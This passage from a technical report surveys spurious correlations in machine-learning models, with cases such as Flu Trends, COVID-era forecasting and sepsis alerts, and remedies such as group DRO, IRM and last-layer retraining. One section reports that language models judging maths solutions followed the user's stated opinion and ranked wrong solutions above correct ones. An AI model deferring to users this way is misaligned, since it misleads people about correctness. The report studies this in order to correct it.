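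Google revised the model again in 2013 to reduce the influence of news coverage. The following winter, its estimates still peaked about 30% above the CDC's, and Lazer and colleagues found that the model did not do significantly better than a simple forecast from two-week-old CDC figures. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

The operators could have corrected much of the error without knowing its cause, because an estimate that was too high one week was likely to be too high the next. Kandula and Shaman (*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, 2019) built a correction from the previous three weeks of Google's estimates and official figures. It reduced the error in the 2012–13 season by 80%. This method works only if correct answers keep arriving soon after the predictions, as the CDC's figures did.

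### Models in early 2020

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, people abruptly changed what they bought. Managers interviewed for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined* said their companies had paused their demand forecasting models and used simple rules instead, such as looking at what they had shipped the day before. One manager said the automated models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well". Hanesbrands, a clothing company with more than 100,000 forecasting models, began checking for unusual outputs every week instead of every month.

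Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, a summary of a press article, mentions problems with fraud detection and inventory management. One consultancy claimed that automation was "in tailspin", while other firms said that their systems were just about coping, with occasional corrections by hand. These accounts include no error rates, and the consultancy sells help with automation, so it has a reason to emphasise the damage.

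Instacart, an online grocery service, used a model to predict whether a particular shop would have a particular product in stock. *How COVID-19 has infected AI models* (Deshpande, 2020) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, as shoppers stripped the shelves of toilet paper, eggs and flour. This is one of the few cases with reported figures, but they are second-hand. Deshpande, writing for Domino Data Lab, which sells model-management software, drew on an interview that Instacart's machine-learning director gave to Fortune magazine.

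Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the model relied on a spurious correlation. Suppose a model assumed that any product seen on the shelf a week ago would still be there. If the shelf had a 1% chance of emptying each day and nobody restocked it, the model would be right 93% of the time. If the daily chance rose to 7%, that would fall to 60%. A recent sighting would still be relevant evidence, but it would go out of date much faster. Instacart retrained its model on the last ten days of shopping data instead of several weeks. That is consistent with this explanation but isn't evidence for it over others, because retraining on recent data can help whatever the cause.

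A second example in Deshpande's article looks more like reliance on a cue. Getty Images, which sells stock photographs, used models to label pictures by subject. A picture of a father working on his laptop at home with his son playing beside him would get labels such as "leisure" instead of "work". The man is working, so the correct label had not changed. The home setting had probably been a good sign of leisure in older photographs and became a poor one when office staff began working from home. Replacing the background while keeping the man and his laptop would test this, but the article doesn't mention anyone doing so.

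In April 2020, a Michigan hospital switched off a model that warned staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was raising too many false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) attribute the false alarms to the Covid-19 pandemic, which had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that 100 patients in a hospital have a fever and 40 of them have bacterial sepsis, so a patient with a fever has a 40% chance of sepsis. If a virus then brings in another 220 patients who have a fever but not sepsis, the chance falls to 40 in 320, or 12.5%. A model that still assigned a 40% risk to patients with a fever would raise far too many alarms, even though sepsis would cause fever as often as before.

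Under the definition based on environments, fever is a cue in this example because the probability of sepsis given fever has changed. Unlike a metal marker on an X-ray, however, fever is an effect of the disease, and a doctor who ignored it would make worse decisions both before and during the pandemic. The model needs more information, such as the result of a test for the virus, to use fever correctly.

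To distinguish a broken cue from a change like this, an investigator would need the original model, its inputs from before and after the change, and correct answers that people recorded the same way throughout. The investigator could then alter one suspected feature at a time and rerun the model. Companies seldom publish any of this. In an emergency, they also have good reason to replace or switch off the model first, and few have much to gain from a long investigation afterwards.

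### Crises that a financial model has never seen

Operators of financial models often have to judge how a model will behave in a crisis unlike any they have seen. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that AI suits everyday supervision, such as checking for fraud, because data is plentiful, the rules are mostly fixed and mistakes do little harm, but that it is much less suited to preventing and managing crises that threaten the whole financial system.

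The first reason is a lack of data. According to a database they cite, a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, is in a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. If crisis years occurred at random, 20 years of data from one country would have a 62% chance of containing none.

Data from other countries and periods would provide more examples of crises, but Danielsson and Uthemann argue that each crisis is unique in the details that matter. Most crises involve heavy borrowing, a rush to hold assets that are easy to sell, and uncertainty about who is in trouble. In 2008, however, the damage spread through risky American mortgages that banks had packaged into complicated securities, and supervisors learned only afterwards which data they should have been watching.

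Supervisors prevent some of the crises that resemble earlier ones, so those that still happen will tend to be the ones for which past data are least useful. Danielsson and Uthemann make a stronger claim. They consider it almost self-evident that supervisors could not have foreseen the crises that happen, since supervisors would have prevented any they could foresee. But authorities can see a danger coming and still fail to act.

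People also change their behaviour in response to policy. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities try to use it for control. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. When governments tried to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, workers and companies changed how they set wages and prices, and the relationship broke down. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data could similarly have broken down if doctors had stopped treating asthmatic patients as urgent cases.

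Other reactions stay hidden until a crisis begins. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025), a talk at a conference on banking supervision research, describes the choice a bank faces after a shock. The bank does best to absorb a small shock, or even to buy while others are selling, but if the shock threatens its survival, it does best to sell before everyone else does.

Suppose that prices never fell by more than 5% at once in the training data, and that the bank bought after every fall. A model could fit these data perfectly and predict that the bank would also buy after a 15% fall, when it would have to sell. The bank would be following the same rule throughout, and the model could make this error without relying on any irrelevant feature. It would fail because the training data included no falls large enough for the rule to lead to selling, so more data from calm years would not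 help.

Danielsson concludes that AI will have the least knowledge when people need it most. He also expects it to speed up crises, from days or weeks to minutes or hours. This is a forecast, but automated selling has made a crisis worse before. He says portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling automatically as prices fall, contributed to the stock market crash of October 1987. The Bank of England retraining study is consistent with his concern that similar models could all react in the same way, because its networks' predictions agreed more during the 2007–08 crisis.

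Danielsson says financial authorities strongly want to be able to trace each decision to a specific mechanism. He considers this unrealistic for complex AI, because explanations produced after a decision are partial and often wrong. He suggests that authorities instead monitor which models firms use and whether many firms depend on the same suppliers. He also proposes that an authority's AI system could communicate directly with firms' systems, for example to find out how they would respond to a particular shock.

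The experiments on attribution methods support his doubts about explanations produced afterwards, but they don't justify giving up on models that people can read from the start, such as the additive model that revealed the asthma pattern. If a bank used such a model for lending, a supervisor could at least see which relationships it depended on, though not whether they would hold in the next crisis. Asking directly about a shock would have the usual limits of stress tests, and the answers could also mislead if managers overrode the models once a real crisis began.

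## Trials of remedies and what they need to know in advance

Every remedy for reliance on a cue needs something that ordinary training data from one environment doesn't supply. Some methods need a person to name the cue and mark the examples that contain it. Others need data from several environments, or an assumption about how examples with the cue behave during training.

### When someone has labelled the cue

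If every training example has a cue label, the developer can divide the data into groups by correct answer and cue, such as the four groups in Waterbirds. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) then minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

min over θ of [max over g of L_g(θ)]

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g.

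In this report's first worked example, a model that uses the cue is wrong on 5% of the training data, but it is wrong on every example in the groups where the cue and the label disagree. A model that uses the core feature is wrong 15% of the time in every group. ERM selects the first model, and group DRO selects the second.

Sagawa and colleagues found that this objective isn't enough for a large network, because once the network has memorised every training example, no group has any loss left to reduce. Group DRO worked well only when they also prevented memorisation, either by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

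| | ERM, standard settings | Group DRO, standard settings | Group DRO, strong penalty | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | no gain | 77.7% |

The penalty alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 21.3%. A network that can't memorise the exceptions loses accuracy on some group, and under ERM that is the smallest one.

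Last-layer retraining needs far fewer cue labels. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They train a network with ERM on all the data, then replace its last layer, the linear classifier that turns the network's internal features into an answer. They fit the new layer on a small dataset in which the groups are equally common and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

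This works because networks trained with ERM often learn features of both the object and the background, even when their predictions depend on the background. The error then comes mostly from how the last layer weights those features. In the earlier maximum-margin example, a single exception changed the classifier's weights from (0.1, 0.3) to (1, 0). Balanced data can similarly shift a last layer's weight to the core feature, if that feature is among its inputs.

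The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on artificial data barely learned the complex feature. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network can also discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrained the classifier on features selected from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

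### When the user can't retrain the model

People who use someone else's language model usually can't change its layers. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) edit the input instead. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the cue is the user's stated opinion. They give the model three versions of the input, in which the user thinks the solution is correct, thinks it is incorrect, or is unsure, and take a weighted average of its answers.

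They prove that, under their assumptions, the right weights give the most accurate predictor whose error doesn't depend on the link between cue and label. The right weight for each version is the probability of its cue value in the training data, given the rest of the text, so a user generally can't recover the weights from the trained model and unlabelled inputs.

For example, suppose a model gives a text a 90% probability of being positive when a cue is present and 10% when it is absent. The probability that the rest of the text supports depends on how often the cue appeared in each class during training. If the cue appeared in 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones, the rest of the text supports a probability of 50%. If it appeared in 50% of the positive examples and 1.2% of the negative ones, the rest of the text supports only 18%.

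Equal weights would give 50% in both cases. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights rank the inputs as well as the best weights, so a poor choice affects the model's confidence but not its AUROC. They also propose checks for choosing between equal weights and weights estimated from the model's own token probabilities.

The researchers tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the cue. They fine-tuned the models on data that strongly linked the cue to the label, then reversed that link in the test data. The table gives average AUROC.

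| | Mathematics | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Fine-tuned models, averaged over edits | 0.725 | 0.930 |
| Models fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| Original models | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Original models, averaged over edits | 0.609 | 0.792 |

Even without fine-tuning, the models followed the user's opinion so closely that they usually ranked wrong solutions above correct ones. Averaging corrected much of this. Deleting the opinion worked slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.619, but gave less reliable confidence. How averaging compares with balanced training also depends on how the researchers fine-tuned the models. When the models were trained to predict only the label, balanced training reached 0.791 on mathematics, compared with 0.676 for averaging.

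The user has to know the cue and all its possible values, and must be able to change the cue without changing anything else. Making that change was easy for the opinions, because a program could insert one of three fixed sentences. For gender, another language model had to rewrite the biographies.

### When the data come from several environments

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is the best one in every environment. Nobody has to name the cue, but the training data must be labelled by environment, and the cue's link to the label must differ between environments.

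The practical version turns this into a penalty. Imagine multiplying all of the model's scores by a number w. If the model already suits environment e, its loss there, R_e, is lowest at w = 1, so the slope of the loss at that point is zero. Training minimises the sum over environments of

R_e + λ × (slope of R_e at w = 1)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit task described earlier. A model that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Its best score is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in the first and ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, in the second. No single score is best in both, so IRM penalises the model. A model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its best score is 1.10 in each and the penalty is zero.

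With the score that best fits the combined data, the penalty on colour is only 0.015λ, while using colour instead of shape reduces the total loss by 0.28. A shape-only model therefore beats a colour-only model only if λ is about 20 or more. In the published test, ERM scored about 17% and IRM about 67%, not far below the 75% maximum achievable from shape alone.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that two environments are often too few. For linear models, they guarantee that IRM finds the core features only when there are more environments than dimensions of spurious features.

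Several cues together can avoid the penalty. Suppose that one cue is right 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, and another is right 90% and then 80%. If their errors are independent, then in each environment both cues are right in 72% of cases, one in 26% and neither in 2%. A model that counts the cues in favour of each label would incur no penalty, and would score 85% if it guessed when the cues disagreed. IRM would therefore select it over a model that uses shape. That model would fail in any environment where both cues reversed.

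Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that a nonlinear model can bring the penalty close to zero in training and still behave like an ERM model in a new environment that differs enough from the training environments.

Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, later built a benchmark called DomainBed (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They gave every method the same search over training settings and tested it on environments held out from seven image collections. No method beat carefully tuned ERM by more than about one point on average. On the coloured digits, IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test environment. Delzer and Bender cite several other independent benchmarks with mixed results.

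Most of DomainBed's datasets test a broader problem than spurious correlations, such as recognising objects in sketches after training on photographs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how these methods perform when one strong cue reverses, but better evidence that developers shouldn't expect much from them when they don't know what will change.

### When nobody has labelled the cue or the environments

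Some methods infer the groups from a model's errors. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues first train a model, preventing it from memorising its training data. If it learns an easy cue, its errors will include many of the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. They then train a second model, giving the misclassified examples much more weight. They report that this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO.

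The method assumes that the first model's errors are exceptions to a cue, but errors can have other causes. Suppose 2% of the examples in a dataset are exceptions and another 3% have the wrong label. A first model that follows the cue will get both kinds wrong, so about 60% of the examples that receive extra weight will have wrong labels. If the first model follows the core feature instead, its errors will be the cases where that feature predicts the wrong label, and the extra weight will push the second model towards the cue.

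Liu and colleagues also needed cue labels for a small validation set, which they used to choose how long to train the first model and how much weight to give its errors. Average accuracy is a poor guide to such choices. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le and colleagues (2025) extract a smaller network from a trained one and conclude that it uses only core features. Their method needs no cue labels for training, but the user still has to choose how much of the network to remove. On CelebA, average accuracy was nearly the same for any amount below 70%, while worst-group accuracy varied much more and was highest at about 40% to 50%. A developer without cue labels couldn't have measured worst-group accuracy, and so couldn't have seen this difference.

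#### Removing a few training examples

Error-based methods also struggle when a cue is rare. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) train a classifier to tell men from women in photographs. Only 10% of the men and none of the women in the training set wear glasses, yet the classifier makes many more errors on women with glasses. Because most of the men don't wear glasses, the network still has to learn other features, and its early errors don't reveal which pictures contain the cue. Early errors don't reveal this even when half of the men wear glasses.

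Mulchandani and Kim then tested which training examples make a network rely on a cue. They drew a line through 100 pictures from one class of CIFAR-10, and later through test pictures from another class. When the 100 pictures were the easiest in their class to recognise, the network relied little or not at all on the line. When they were the hardest, it often misclassified test pictures with the line. This fits the account of gradient starvation, because the line can still reduce the network's error on hard pictures after the error on easy ones is almost gone.

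Their remedy is to find and remove a small part of the training data that contains these influential examples, without identifying the cue. They report that it also achieves state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks with strong cues. Their university, NC State (2025), says in a press release that the removal has no significant adverse effects.

The choice of examples matters, though. In Waterbirds, the hard examples tend to be exceptions to the spurious correlation, so discarding them would strengthen it. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that existing pruning algorithms, which people use to save computing time, can produce highly biased classifiers.

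Removing the examples that contain a spurious pattern may not help once a network has trained on them. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers trained networks for 70 passes through data with a planted pattern, then deleted every example that contained it and trained for another 70 passes. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before.

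### A comparison with very few exceptions

Most published trials use datasets with hundreds of exceptions to the cue. Delzer and Bender compared five remedies on datasets with far fewer. Apart from one small medical dataset, each had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups had eight images for training and two for validation.

Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested three methods based on explanations of the model:

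- P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal activity that represents the cue, as TCAV does, and removes that component from every image's activity.
- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction and retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the model changes its answer. If an expert says that the correct answer hasn't changed, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

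The table shows average test results over nine datasets. Every method that needs cue labels was given correct ones. The middle column weights all groups equally.

| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
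| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD did best overall, but on one set of tissue images it didn't improve average accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful. The "expert" was a second network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. A person could replace that network when the task is to recognise smiles, but not when it is to detect a tumour mutation that pathologists can't see.

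The comparison also put two of the methods at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining works best on held-out examples, but here it reused training images that the networks had mostly memorised. The researchers applied group DRO to networks that had already finished training, so it had little error left to correct. These results therefore don't contradict group DRO's success on the full Waterbirds and CelebA datasets.

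Having few exceptions also makes it hard to choose between versions of a corrected model. With two validation images in a group, a model that is right half the time has a 25% chance of getting both right. Among 20 such models, about five would look perfect on that group.

Delzer and Bender also tried to produce the cue labels automatically with SpRAy. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, even though they knew what the cue was. In one case, SpRAy put 30 images into a group that should have had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there.

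### What a remedy costs in ordinary accuracy

A model that stops using a cue loses accuracy in the original environment, where the cue does predict the label. In the first worked example, it loses ten points. The loss is usually smaller on image benchmarks, where the core feature is nearly sufficient. With early stopping, group DRO had an average accuracy of 93.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 93.8% for ERM. The figures were 91.8% and 94.6% on CelebA, and 81.4% and 82.8% on MNLI.

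Whether group DRO is worth using depends on how common the exceptions will be. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training photographs. If they are the worst group for both models, accuracy on them was 25.0% with ERM and 88.3% with group DRO. At 0.85%, ERM still makes fewer errors overall. Group DRO would make fewer if blond men made up more than about 5% of the photographs and the other groups kept their relative sizes.

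### When removing one cue strengthens another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, described earlier, to test remedies on data with two cues, the background and a second object. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue tended to increase reliance on the other. The paper found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where the cues were texture, backgrounds and a watermark.

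This can happen even if the model gives the remaining cue no more weight than before. Suppose the background and the second object each agree with the label 95% of the time, the car agrees with it 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The best predictor adds log odds of 2.94 for each of the two cues and 1.73 for the car. In a picture with a typical background but a misleading object, the two cues cancel out and the prediction depends only on the car, so the model is right 85% of the time.

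Suppose a developer balances the data by background. The background no longer predicts anything, so the model gives it no weight. The object's weight of 2.94 still exceeds the car's 1.73, so the model gets all of these pictures wrong.

A developer may also correct the wrong cue. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to search for the planted cue in tissue images, but it picked out a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. In the blond-hair data, it grouped pictures by background colour instead of gender. Balancing the data by these groups could have left the planted cue in place.

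### Options for an operator who can't name the cue

As the example of the two worlds showed, no training method can identify the cue from one environment's data without further assumptions. An operator may still be able to get the missing information indirectly.

One alternative to labelling groups by hand is to search for candidate cues and treat them as labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used the rules found by UNMASK to form groups for last-layer retraining. On online comments, this matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy achieved with hand-labelled groups. The approach works only for cues that the search can find.

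Another approach is to ask people to judge the model's behaviour instead of its inputs. In CFKD, the expert needs to know whether an edited face is still smiling, but doesn't need to know that the watermark is the cue. The penalty for needless tool calls described earlier also reduced searches without anyone identifying the tag that triggered them. Both methods require a person or another model to know the right behaviour.

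The operator can also collect labelled examples from the new environment and retrain the last layer on them. This can restore accuracy quickly, but it doesn't necessarily make the model rely on the core feature. In the first worked example, a retrained layer would learn to predict the opposite of what the cue indicated, and it would fail again if the correlation reversed again.
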